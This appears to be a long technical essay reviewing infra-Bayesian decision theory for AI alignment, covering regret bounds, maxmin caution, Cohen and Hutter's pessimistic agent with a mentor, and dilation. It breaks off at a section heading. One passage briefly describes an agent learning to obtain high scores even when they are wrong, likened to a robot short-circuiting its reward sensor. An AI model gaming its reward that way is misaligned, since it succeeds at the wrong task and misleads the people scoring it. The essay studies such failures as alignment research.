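A betting game in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows why one might want hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Omega, a very good predictor, asks an opponent one of two yes-no questions. The opponent may bet on yes, bet on no or decline, and wins $1.10 for a correct bet and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks that each answer is equally likely to be yes or no and that his bets influence neither the answers nor Omega's choice of question. He expects to gain $0.05 by betting, so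 he bets. He would also bet under any other single distribution in which his bets have no such influence, because yes or no would have a probability of at least one half. But Omega has predicted his bets and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so he loses $0.475 on average.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega chooses the question. Every bet then loses money in the worst case, so she declines. Bob could also protect himself by allowing that Omega's choice depends on his bets, though this would be an odd belief about cause and effect. Ingrid could do better than declining if she had a coin that Omega couldn't predict. Letting the coin decide her bet would gain her $0.05 on average, whichever question Omega asks.

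### A true law without the whole truth

Kosoy's central claim is that an agent can include a coarse but true law among its hypotheses when it cannot include the full truth. She suggests imagining a prior over complete environments that is far too complex to compute with, then turning it into a prior over laws by replacing each environment with a manageable law that omits some of its detail. If one of the original environments is true, so is the law that replaces it.

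*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that cooks, cleans and moves things. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the behaviour of objects fairly well. The people in the house are harder to predict, and what they do may depend on how the robot has treated them. A law can give precise probabilities for the objects and a wide set of distributions for the people.

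Several laws can be true at once. If every even bit is 0, then every fourth bit is also 0. The vacuous law, which allows any sequence of bits, is true as well. An agent that has learned the law about even bits can stop planning for an even bit to be 1, even though the vacuous law allows it. In this sense, the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

The argument weakens the realizability assumption, but the class must still contain a law that is both true and informative enough to be worth acting on. Appel and Kosoy describe this form of the assumption as much weaker and more realistic, which is fair, but how much weaker it is depends on how detailed a law must be to be useful.

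### Regret against a law

To judge whether an agent learns, the theory compares the agent's results with what it could have guaranteed if it had known a true law from the start. A policy's regret against a law is the highest worst-case reward that any policy can achieve under that law, minus the policy's own worst-case reward under it. A class of laws is learnable if some way of choosing policies makes the average regret per round approach zero for every law in the class as the agent's time horizon grows.

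Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One law in its class is that the first machine pays between 0.4 and 0.9 on average and the second between 0.5 and 0.6. The agent can guarantee 0.5 per round by playing the second machine, so the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 500. An agent that always plays the second machine has no regret against this law, even if the first machine actually pays 0.8. But if the class also contains the law that the first machine pays at least 0.75, which is also true, the benchmark for that law is 750. The second machine pays at most 600, so the agent falls at least 150 short. An agent with low regret against every law in its class must therefore earn about as much as the highest benchmark among the true laws.

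Problems of this kind, in which every round offers the same choices, are called bandits. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gives each choice a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes. This is equivalent to a game in which the agent makes a choice and an adversary picks a distribution from that choice's credal set. Kosoy measures regret against the value of this game. She gives an algorithm for hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, with an upper bound on its regret, and proves lower bounds for some special cases.

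In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi argues briefly that such bandits are always learnable. The agent mostly plays whichever machine has the best average so far, and tries the others more and more rarely. If a law guarantees at least 0.5 from some machine, that machine's average will in the long run be at least 0.5, whatever the adversary does. The machine the agent plays most has an average at least as good, or the agent would switch. The adversary can see the agent's whole policy and may give high rewards for a while to mislead it, but this fails because the agent abandons a machine once its average falls.

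Kosoy has also proved learnability for a wider class, in which the world has finitely many hidden states and the agent can always reach any state from any other. The last condition excludes traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences. If one of two first moves leads to permanent bliss and the other to permanent misery, and two hypotheses disagree about which is which, no policy has low regret under both. Classical theory has the same difficulty, and infra-Bayesianism is not meant to solve it.

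### How fast can an agent learn?

Appel and Kosoy put these ideas into a general framework. In each of T rounds the agent takes an action a, receives an observation o, and calculates its reward r(a, o), a number between 0 and 1, with a function it knows. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action. Nature may choose any distribution from that set in each round, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. If f(a) is the lowest expected reward that M allows for action a, the regret of a policy π against M is

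Reg(π, M, T) = max over θ of [ T · max f(a) − E(total reward of π in θ) ]

where θ ranges over all the environments that stay within M's credal sets. Much work on adversarial environments uses a different benchmark, the best fixed action with hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid it because an earlier result gives cases of this kind in which regret against that benchmark grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

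Their algorithm has an estimator, which forecasts what each action will lead to, and a decision rule, which uses the forecasts. The estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's forecast when it lies outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true hypothesis would profit steadily from forecasts outside its set, but its wealth can't exceed the fixed total, so such forecasts must become rare. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total forecasting error over any number of rounds is at most about 12 with 99% probability, on a scale where a single round's error is at most 1.

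Another bettor bets that the market overestimates rewards. Ordinary Bayesian learning does not need this check, because its accurate forecasts are also accurate about reward. With credal sets, a forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a machine pays at least 0.7, and the machine always pays 0.8. A market that keeps forecasting 0.9 satisfies the hypothesis but overestimates the reward by 0.1.

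The decision rule weighs how much reward the agent could miss if some hypothesis were true against how much its action would reveal about that hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient that measures how hard this trade-off is for a given class of hypotheses. The class is learnable if the coefficient falls fast enough as the forecasts improve and the estimator's errors are small enough. If the coefficient falls too slowly, no algorithm can learn the class at a useful rate.

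Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to tasks with T episodes of H steps each, S states and A actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm's regret is of order H√(S³AT), compared with H²∛(SAT²) for the best earlier result, from research on multi-agent learning. The important difference is that regret now grows with the square root of T instead of its two-thirds power.

Part of the apparent improvement comes from how reward is scaled. The earlier work let an episode's reward grow with its length, while Appel and Kosoy essentially cap it at 1, and they attribute one factor of H to this difference. Without that factor, the new bound is lower only if T exceeds S⁷A, which is 50 million episodes with 10 states and 5 actions. At that point, with 10 steps per episode, both bounds allow an average regret of about 0.1 per episode. These are worst-case bounds, so the algorithms may do much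 better, but the theorem is mainly informative about very long runs.

For the linear bandits in Kosoy's earlier work, the regret bound is now proportional to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class rather than the square of that number, which makes it 20 times lower for a class with 20 dimensions.

Appel and Kosoy do not have an efficient algorithm for the episodic task, and they left open whether any algorithm could achieve regret of order √T with a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Earlier researchers achieved both for a related game in which the agent sees its opponent's moves. That assumption would be unnatural here, because the "opponent" stands for whatever the agent can't describe. An agent that needs coarse hypotheses because its computing power is limited can't yet use Appel and Kosoy's algorithm on a problem of realistic size.

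### How detailed must a law be?

The guarantee concerns worst cases, and Matolcsi shows that a policy can satisfy it and still choose badly in an ordinary world. In his examples, one action is worse than another whatever the agent observes. The first example is a classical agent whose hypotheses all describe the observations as independent flips of a coin with some bias. Its policy is to take the bad action until the flips stop alternating perfectly between heads and tails, and the good action from then on. Under any of the hypotheses, the alternation soon ends, so the policy takes the bad action only about twice on average and its regret is tiny. But in a world where the flips always alternate, it takes the bad action forever.

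Laws can prevent some of these failures. Suppose that an agent loses 1 whenever it observes a 1, and a further 0.1 whenever it takes the bad action. It observes a 1 in every round whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1, and a 0 in every other round. About 60.8% of rounds are square-free. Suppose also that this sequence triggers a flaw in the agent's policy that makes it take the bad action in every round. The agent then loses about 0.708 per round on average.

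If the agent's only law is that positions divisible by 4 contain a 0, the worst case for a sensible policy is a 1 everywhere else, where it loses 0.75 per round. The flawed policy does no worse than that, so it has no regret and the theorem doesn't rule out the flaw. If the agent also has the law that positions divisible by 4 or 9 contain a 0, a sensible policy loses at most 0.667 per round. The flawed policy can lose 0.708, so its regret grows in every round and a learning agent can't have this flaw.

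The agent needs to know enough to explain most of the good observations, but it does not need to know about square-free numbers. But the good observations it leaves unexplained must add less loss than the mistake the guarantee is supposed to prevent. If the bad action added only 0.05 to the loss, the second law would not be detailed enough either.

Matolcsi illustrates the same point with a story. An agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. It is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, as it expects in a world that is as bad as its laws allow. Then the rain stops, and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. If these pleasures outweigh a burnt hand, the worst case does not include them, and the theorem no longer restricts what the agent does, so it may touch the stove.

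One proposed remedy is a law that events unrelated to the stove cause no more than a certain average loss. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can formulate it. An average over a fixed number of rounds fails in a world where good and bad periods keep getting longer. An average over the agent's whole life requires the law to specify the length of that life, and hypotheses that specify it can be impossible to learn. For example, to test the claim that stoves turn things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, the agent would have to spend half its life getting burnt.

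Matolcsi also questions how far the bit sequence counts against Bayesianism. Solomonoff induction is an idealised Bayesian method whose prior covers every computable sequence and favours simple ones. He cites a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which implies that this method learns to predict the even bits when they are always the same, even if the odd bits are uncomputable. Whether it also learns when the even bits are only probably 1 is an open question. Solomonoff induction can't run on any real computer, so the result doesn't help a bounded agent, but it shows that Kosoy's example is not a problem for every Bayesian prior that omits the truth.

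Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees are currently weak, although they improve on the classical ones. A useful class of laws would have to explain nearly every good event the agent encounters and still fit inside an agent smaller than its environment. He doubts that theory can establish whether such a class exists.

A defender of the theory replies in the comments that touching the stove is exploration, and that early chemists must have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answers that his agent has finished exploring and has been burnt many times. The defender accepts that low regret does not rule out touching the stove, but argues that natural algorithms wouldn't do it. They follow the best policy for some hypothesis that is still plausible, so they would touch the stove only if that policy included doing so. The defender proposes a stricter criterion to exclude the behaviour, but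 withdraws this first proposal because two laws can both be true without sharing a best policy. The defender also expects that a prior can be both rich and manageable, since deep learning does well in many fields with simple algorithms.

The reply about natural algorithms is plausible, but it relies on how particular algorithms behave and not on the regret theorem, so Matolcsi's criticism of what the theorem guarantees seems correct.

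### When no observation shows what an outcome is worth

Appel and Kosoy's agent knows from the start the function r(a, o), which gives how good an action a and an observation o are together. Its laws may leave open what it will observe, but not the values of r. The theorems therefore apply to an environment that the agent cannot describe, but not to an objective that it cannot describe, because such an objective would leave part of r unspecified.

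In some cases the agent can turn the second kind of gap into the first by making the reward part of the observation. If a person gave a truthful score after every action, the agent could treat the scores as observations, and the theorems would apply without change. The agent would not need to know why an outcome scored well. But it would learn to obtain high scores, even if they were wrong. An agent with low regret could then be succeeding at the wrong task, like the robot that short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower.

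Without such scores, each hypothesis has to include a reward function as well as a law. Take the three actions from the first section and two possible goals. The inferred goal values A, B and C at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the other values them at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose the agent's observations have the same probabilities under both goals. An agent that takes A in a fraction x of rounds and C in the rest has an average regret of 0.4(1 − x) if the inferred goal is right and 0.7x if the other one is. The worst case is smallest at x = 4/11, where both regrets are about 0.25. Including B does not help, and neither does adapting to observations, because they give no evidence about which goal is right. Total regret is about 250 after 1,000 rounds and 250,000 after a million, so the average never falls. The class is therefore not learnable, even though neither goal involves a trap and the agent can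 change its action in every round.

One could instead leave the goal open within a single law and use the worst case over both goals as the benchmark. The agent can then calculate its best policy immediately and has no regret from the first round, but only because the benchmark no longer depends on which goal is right. If the agent happens to favour the wrong goal, it will keep doing so indefinitely and still have no regret by this benchmark.

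For the agent to learn the goal, some hypothesis must connect the goal to what the agent observes. Suppose asking (action C) produces a "yes" with probability 0.6 if the inferred goal is right and 0.4 if the other one is. After about 130 answers, the majority answer indicates the right goal 99% of the time. The agent loses at most 52 in reward by asking these questions, and it can remove the remaining doubt by asking further questions increasingly rarely.

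But these probabilities are precise, and the household robot needed laws because people are hard to describe precisely. Suppose the agent can say only that the probability of "yes" is between 0.5 and 0.7 under the inferred goal and between 0.3 and 0.5 under the other. Both ranges include 0.5, so if the person answers "yes" half the time, no number of answers can distinguish the goals, and the average regret stays at about 0.25 or more. The agent can learn only if it can take an action for which the two sets of possible observations do not overlap. A coarser law about people is more likely to be true, but it makes their behaviour weaker evidence of what they want.

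People may also value things that the agent never observes. Kosoy tells Filan that human values can't necessarily be expressed in terms of a person's inputs and outputs. She gives this as a reason to model agents as part of the physical world instead of as systems that only exchange signals with it. A reward function of the form r(a, o) gives two worlds the same score if they produce the same observations forever, even if one world is much better than the other.

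The coarsening argument has a counterpart for goals. A partial description of the right objective, such as "C is worth at least 0.5", may be true and on the agent's list even if the full objective is not, and an infrafunction lets the agent act on it. But the argument about environments also relied on the agent learning which laws are true. A single 1 in an even position refutes the law that even bits are 0. If C is really worth 0.2, nothing the agent sees after taking C refutes the claim that it is worth at least 0.5, unless a further law connects value to observation. Without such a law, each observation is as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so an agent that starts with a credence of 0.8 in the claim and updates by Bayes' rule will still have a credence of 0.8 after a million rounds.

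## Does planning for the worst case make an agent too cautious?

An agent that cannot test a claim about its goal can still guard against the claim being false. Critics of maxmin object that it makes the agent give up too much for this protection. In one formal version of the objection, the agent is so cautious that it ignores all its evidence.

### A rule that ignores the data

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) studies a policy maker who must adopt a new policy or keep the status quo. Her data only partly identify the policy's effect, so even unlimited data of the same kind might not show which option is better. In the paper's main example, she has estimates of the effect in other countries and assumes that the effect at home can differ from theirs only by a limited amount.

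In an example with numbers from the paper's illustration, a policy maker has an estimate of a policy's effect in one other country. The estimate has a standard error of 3.9, the effects in the two countries differ by at most 18.75, and the status quo is worth 0. If she plans to adopt the policy when the estimate exceeds 20, the worst case is an effect of about 16 abroad and −2.5 at home. Sampling error then pushes the estimate above 20 about 17% of the time, so the plan loses 0.42 on average. Keeping the status quo regardless of the data loses nothing, so it is the maxmin choice. Raising the threshold to 100 would make the average loss tiny but not zero, because normally distributed errors have no upper limit. Under maxmin, she therefore keeps the status quo even if the estimate is 100 and the policy would almost certainly help.

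The theorem covers any problem of this kind in which the status quo has its lowest value in a state where it is still the better option. No plan can beat the status quo in that state, so no plan can have a better worst case. Leonard Savage criticised maxmin on similar grounds in 1951. In 2004, Charles Manski found the same behaviour for a policy whose effect the data would eventually reveal, so the maxmin rule causes this behaviour, rather than gaps in the data.

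The result also applies to an agent with a missing objective. Suppose the agent knows that C (leaving things as they are and asking) is worth 0.5, while A (pursuing the inferred goal hard) may be worth anything from 0 to 1. If people's ratings of A contain normally distributed errors, no ratings, however favourable, will make a maxmin agent choose A over C. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if both options can be arbitrarily bad, typically every plan is maxmin optimal. This is similar to the vacuous set at ε = 1, under which every action scored 0.

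A plan is dominated if another plan does at least as well in every state and better in some. Provably, no plan here is dominated, not even one that adopts the policy only when the estimates look bad. This is because when the effect abroad is near zero, the effect at home may be positive or negative, and a plan that adopts the policy more often does better in the first case and worse in the second.

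Minimax regret does use the data, because keeping the status quo also causes regret if the policy would have helped. When the possible difference between countries is below about 1.25 standard errors, the rule adopts the policy if a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. Here the possible difference is 4.8 standard errors, and the rule limits regret by giving the policy to part of the population. Under one optimal plan, nobody gets the policy if the estimate is below −18.75, everybody gets it if the estimate is above 18.75, and the share rises steadily in between, reaching 77% at an estimate of 10. The largest expected regret of this plan is about 9.4, compared with 12.5 for adopting the policy fully whenever the estimate is positive.

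Another optimal plan differs in that, at an estimate of 18.75, it gives the policy to 90% of the population instead of everybody. Any weighted average of the two plans is also optimal. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the plan that splits the population least often, since policy makers may dislike treating people differently at random.

An infra-Bayesian agent can use maxmin and still respond to the data, because it averages over laws and takes the worst case only within each one. Suppose each law fixes the policy's effect abroad and limits the effect at home only to within 18.75 of it, and the agent's prior is uniform over a wide range of effects abroad. The agent then values the policy as if the effect at home were 18.75 lower than abroad, so it adopts the policy once the estimated effect abroad exceeds 18.75. This is still cautious, but the agent would have ignored the estimate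 if the effect abroad had also been inside a single credal set. How cautious an infra-Bayesian agent is therefore depends heavily on which uncertainties its designers put in the prior and which they put in the credal sets.

### Two bandits

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they call the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles small problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. The agent stores only the extreme points of its set, which are enough to find the worst case. As a check, they gave the agent a set with a single member, and its choices in four bandit problems exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

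Their adversarial bandit has two slot machines. Machine 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and machine 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chooses new probabilities before every round, perhaps to harm the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays machine 2, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4 per round. At worst, the probabilities are 0.7 for machine 1 and 0.4 for machine 2, and the agent averages 0.3 less per round than it would have on machine 1. A Bayesian agent that is certain of those two probabilities always plays machine 1. If they are really 0.3 and 0.8, it averages 0.5 less per round than it would have on machine 2.

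That Bayesian does badly because it is certain of something it has no evidence for. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian that spread its credence evenly over the permitted probabilities would also play machine 2. They add that the infra-Bayesian agent would keep playing machine 2 even if machine 1 repeatedly paid more, and they defend this because the mechanism might be using machine 1 as a lure. The defence is sound if such a mechanism is a serious possibility. If machine 1 simply pays 0.7 and machine 2 pays 0.4, the agent earns 300,000 less over a million rounds than it would have earned on machine 1. It can't do better because its only hypothesis is that past rounds reveal nothing about future ones.

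In the trap bandit, one machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better machine also has a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which machine is better, but treats whether the world is safe or risky as Knightian uncertainty. The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action with the highest expected reward.

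| True worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% risky | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These regrets imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that the trap had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each time the agent played it. Playing the trap is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, 9.6 less than playing the other machine. In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent plays the trap once in its median run. The Bayesian with the wrong prior plays it between 63 and 64 times in its median run, probably because it keeps playing the trap until the first catastrophe shows that the world is risky.

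A Bayesian with credence q in a risky world expects 0.7 − 10q from the better machine and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the better machine once q exceeds 0.04. The threshold is the same while it is still unsure which machine is better. A Bayesian that started with a credence of 0.1 or 0.5 would therefore make practically the same choices as the infra-Bayesian agent. It would avoid the same catastrophes in risky worlds and have the same regret of about 39.6 in safe ones.

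The gap between 9.6 and 609.6 therefore comes from assigning a probability of 1% to something that is true 99% of the time. It is not evidence that sets of hypotheses work better than a prior in general. With a set, designers who cannot justify any particular probability need not choose one. They must still choose which hypotheses to include, and the experiments do not test what happens when the true one is left out. An infra-Bayesian agent whose set contained only safe worlds would play the trap as readily as the misled Bayesian agent.

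The agent's caution also depends on how much it would lose in a catastrophe. If the loss were less than 40, the better machine would be worth playing even in a risky world, and the infra-Bayesian agent would play it. With a loss of 1,000, the agent avoids that machine, so it never gathers the evidence that could show the world is safe. In a safe world, it therefore gives up 0.4 in nearly every round for as long as it runs.

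### What maxmin guarantees

Vanessa Kosoy has defended maxmin in several ways, starting with its guarantees. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which she wrote with Diffractor, explains that these are lower bounds on expected utility, and that an agent that isn't facing an adversary will do better than its bound. A high bound is worth having, but choosing only by the bound can mean giving up a lot of expected utility to raise it slightly. Among the six gambles on the coin, a maxmin agent chose the certain 2.35 over a gamble with an expected value between 2.28 and 2.70, giving up as much as 0.35 to raise its guarantee by 0.07.

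Kosoy tells Filan that maxmin gives optimal results in zero-sum games, where the opponent really does want the agent to lose. In other games, she expects agents to learn to play only "rationalizable" strategies, meaning those that make sense for a player who assumes that the others are rational too. Each agent would then earn at least its best worst-case payoff against such strategies. She had not proved this weaker result at the time of the interview. Suppose an agent can take 1 for certain or try for 3, but trying for 3 yields 0 if the other player makes a move that only hurts them both. A plain maxmin agent takes the 1, but one that had learned that the other player never makes such moves would try for the 3.

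A prior over laws reduces an agent's caution. A critic of the theory remarked that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, yet he does not plan on that basis. The infra-Bayesian reply is that an agent can learn a law that puts an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. The agent can learn this law because it can observe how often strokes happen, so the reply does not help with an objective that no observation gives evidence about.

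Kosoy also argues that maxmin is more flexible than it looks. Many standards for a good policy require it to earn at least a certain amount of reward in each environment, where the amount may vary between environments. An agent can aim at any such standard by subtracting the required amount from its reward and applying maxmin to the result. If the required amount is the most that any policy could earn in that environment, this is minimax regret. So the policy maker who ignored her data could have used them under maxmin too, by applying the rule to her shortfall from the best option instead of to welfare. Kosoy concedes that a framework that can express almost any standard gives little guidance on which one to adopt.

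### Learnability as a test for decision rules

In another argument, Kosoy asks which decision rules would let an agent learn the classes of laws that a maxmin agent can learn, such as those describing worlds with finitely many states and no traps. The Hurwicz rule allows this at every level of pessimism, with maxmin as one extreme. Rules that assign a higher value to a law when its credal set is larger seem to allow it too. These rules in effect treat nature as the agent's partner, and Kosoy does not find them very interesting.

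Other natural rules fail. For example, an agent with two reward functions might find the worst case under each separately and add the results. Kosoy says that classes of laws are not in general learnable under this rule. The rule can also be too cautious. Suppose an action always earns 1 under one reward function and 0 under the other, but nature decides which. The action's worst case is 0 under each function, so the rule values it at 0, although its total reward is always 1. An agent with two candidate goals should therefore combine them before it looks for the worst case.

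Kosoy leaves open whether any rules besides those that pass are learnable. She says that if none are, this would justify maxmin in a new way, since the classical axioms of decision theory do not mention learning. But it would justify the Hurwicz rule equally well, including its most optimistic version, so it would not show that an agent should plan for the worst. The argument is also weak where no rule makes learning possible, as was the case for two goals that predict the same observations.

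### Can maxmin imitate a more optimistic rule?

If the Hurwicz rule also passes, an agent could simply use it and avoid the charge of pessimism. Kosoy replies that the Hurwicz rule reduces to maxmin with a smaller set. Let K be the agent's credal set, α its degree of pessimism and a\* the action that the Hurwicz rule selects. Let μ\* be the distribution in K under which a\* does best. The smaller set is

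K′ = {αμ + (1 − α)μ\* : μ is in K}

For any action a, the worst case over K′ is α times its worst case over K, plus 1 − α times its value under μ\*. This can't exceed the Hurwicz score of a, because the value under μ\* is at most the best case for a. The two are equal for a\*. No action has a higher Hurwicz score than a\*, so no action has a better worst case over K′, and a maxmin agent with K′ can choose a\*.

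In the coin example, an agent with α = 0.75 chose gamble 3. That gamble does best when the probability of heads is 0.70, so K′ runs from 0.385 to 0.70. Over this range, the gamble's worst case is 2.385, which is better than the certain 2.35, so maxmin selects it too.

The proof is correct, but it gives only limited support to worst-case planning. To construct K′, the agent must already know what the Hurwicz rule would choose, so the reduction doesn't help it decide. K′ is also skewed in favour of the chosen action, which is odd for a set that represents beliefs. Kosoy replies that if an agent's prior favours simple hypotheses, its utility function is simple and α is not too small, the prior that corresponds to K′ still favours simple hypotheses, so little changes. If the utility function is complicated, the new prior is biased, and human goals are very likely complicated. Kosoy does not claim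 that the reduction is a reason to accept the Hurwicz rule.

The reduction shows that whether an agent is too cautious depends on both its decision rule and its set of probability distributions. An agent that plans for the worst case over a narrow set may be bolder than one that uses a milder rule over a wide set.

### Between the minimum and the average

An agent with several candidate goals can also soften the minimum itself. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* considers a family of means that runs from the minimum through the geometric mean to the ordinary average. With weights wᵢ that sum to 1, the mean of order p is

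Mₚ = (w₁U₁^p + … + wₙUₙ^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1, this mean is the ordinary weighted average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the weighted geometric mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum, whatever the weights. Diffractor proves that every mean in this range is an infrafunction.

In this example, the inferred goal has a weight of 0.7, and the goal that values A, B and C at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 has the remaining 0.3.

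| Action | Average (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The average selects A, the geometric mean selects the moderate action B, and the minimum selects C. An agent that can randomise can improve on B with an even mixture of A and C, which is equally good by the inferred goal and better by the other. Such an agent takes A with probability 1 under the average, about 0.43 under the geometric mean and 0.27 under the minimum, and otherwise takes C. Designers who find maxmin too cautious and the average too bold can therefore choose a rule in between, although the mathematics does not determine the value of p.

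Like the geometric mean, the other means above the minimum require a list of goals, so they help little with the catch-all. The geometric mean can also be as sensitive to a single goal as the minimum is. If an action has value 0 under any goal on the list, its geometric mean is 0, however little weight that goal has. Adding the function that is 0 everywhere, even with a weight of one in a million, would again give every action the same score.

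### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep the worst-case rule but adjust how many models it covers. Their agent has a prior over complete models of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models in order of current probability, highest first, until their total exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case over those models. If four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, an agent with β = 0.8 considers two of them and an agent with β = 0.95 considers three.

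Such a pessimist avoids unfamiliar actions, so it might never learn that any of them are good. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They therefore give their agent a mentor, such as a person, who can act on its behalf. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities. It calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both models were right, and defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

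The trap bandit shows how the mentor helps. Suppose the agent starts with equal credence in a safe and a risky world, has β = 0.95, and has a mentor who always plays the better machine. Each play without a catastrophe multiplies the odds of a risky world by 0.99. After 293 such plays, the agent's credence in a risky world falls below 5%, so it drops that model and starts playing the better machine itself. The agent of Aryal and colleagues never drops the risky worlds from its set. The mentor still takes a risk, because in a risky world it would have a 95% chance of a catastrophe within those 293 plays.

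The paper's performance results say that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened. With a high enough β, the agent will probably never be the one to make E happen for the first time. More exactly, the probability that it never does so is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

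where w is the prior probability of the true model of the world. The number c depends on a pessimistic copy of that model, which is identical until E happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. It is the prior probability of the copy divided by w. As long as E has not happened, the copy has predicted everything as well as the true model has, so evidence cannot lower its probability relative to the true model. If β is high enough to keep the copy in the set, the worst-case value of causing E is zero, and the agent either does something else or defers.

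This result is unusually relevant to an objective that nobody can express, because nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad. The agent is safe because no observation can refute the claim that E would be a disaster until E happens. A similar limit on evidence was a problem in the previous section, where no observation could refute a false claim about what an outcome is worth.

The theorems rely on strong assumptions. The true world must be among the agent's models and the mentor among its models of mentors, an assumption called realizability. Considering every computable model would meet the requirement about the world, but then no real computer could run the agent. Rewards must have known bounds, and the rewards that actually occur must stay above some positive minimum. Some program within the agent's computational limits must be able to recognise E, even if nobody knows which program.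 The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

The required β can also be very close to 1. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 0.01 and its pessimistic copy is a thousand times less probable. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, β must be at least 0.9999999. If the agent first watched the mentor long enough to raise the probability of the true model to 0.5, β could fall to 0.999995. Even then, the agent would have to plan for models it considers extremely improbable.

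Cohen and Hutter show that a pessimistic agent can improve on its mentor. In their example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. At any level of pessimism β, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But the safety theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing an unprecedented poisoning will also tend to avoid causing an unprecedented cure, if a program of similar complexity can recognise the cure. The performance results do not rule this out, because they guarantee only that the agent will do as well as the mentor.

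Relying on precedent also leaves a gap in the protection, because the theorem no longer applies to an event once the mentor has caused it. For example, if a robot arm's mentor has always carried the cups too far from the table, the arm may keep doing so even if the missing objective is to keep them close to it.

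## Can evidence about the objective leave the agent less certain?

An agent that defers to a mentor, or asks people what they want, is meant to become more certain from their answers. If it has one probability for each claim, it can never expect every possible answer to lower its confidence in a claim, because its current probability is the average of those it expects to have later. If it instead has a credal set (a set of probability distributions), its range of probabilities for a claim can widen whichever answer it gets, an effect called dilation.

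Suppose an instruction could mean either of two goals on the agent's list. Let S be the claim that it meant the first. The agent has good evidence that the chance of S is 1/2. Let X be the claim that the agent's proposed action is acceptable under the missing objective. The agent can say only that the probability of X is between 0.1 and 0.9, and S and X are independent under every distribution in its credal set. A person who knows whether each claim is true tells the agent only whether S and X have the same truth value.

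Take one distribution from the set and write x for the probability it gives to X.

| | X true | X false |
|---|---|---|
| S true | x/2 | (1 − x)/2 |
| S false | x/2 | (1 − x)/2 |

The claims agree in the top left and bottom right cells, which together have probability 1/2 whatever x is. If the person says "agree", the probability of S becomes (x/2)/(1/2) = x. If she says "disagree", it becomes 1 − x. The probability of S was exactly 0.5 before she answered, but after either answer it can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, because x can. The agent also learns nothing about the missing objective, because the probability of X is still x after either answer.

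Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. The definition concerns a set of possible results, exactly one of which will occur. With L for the lowest probability in the set and H for the highest, the results dilate S if, for every result e,

L(S | e) < L(S) ≤ H(S) < H(S | e)

They proved that dilation can occur only if the result is evidence for S under some distributions and against S under others. The result must lower the probability of S under any distribution that gives S its lowest probability afterwards, and raise it under any that gives S its highest. Here "agree" is evidence against S if x is 0.1 and for S if x is 0.9. If the credal set is closed and convex, it must also contain a distribution under which the result is irrelevant to S. Here that is the distribution with x = 0.5.

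### Paying not to be told

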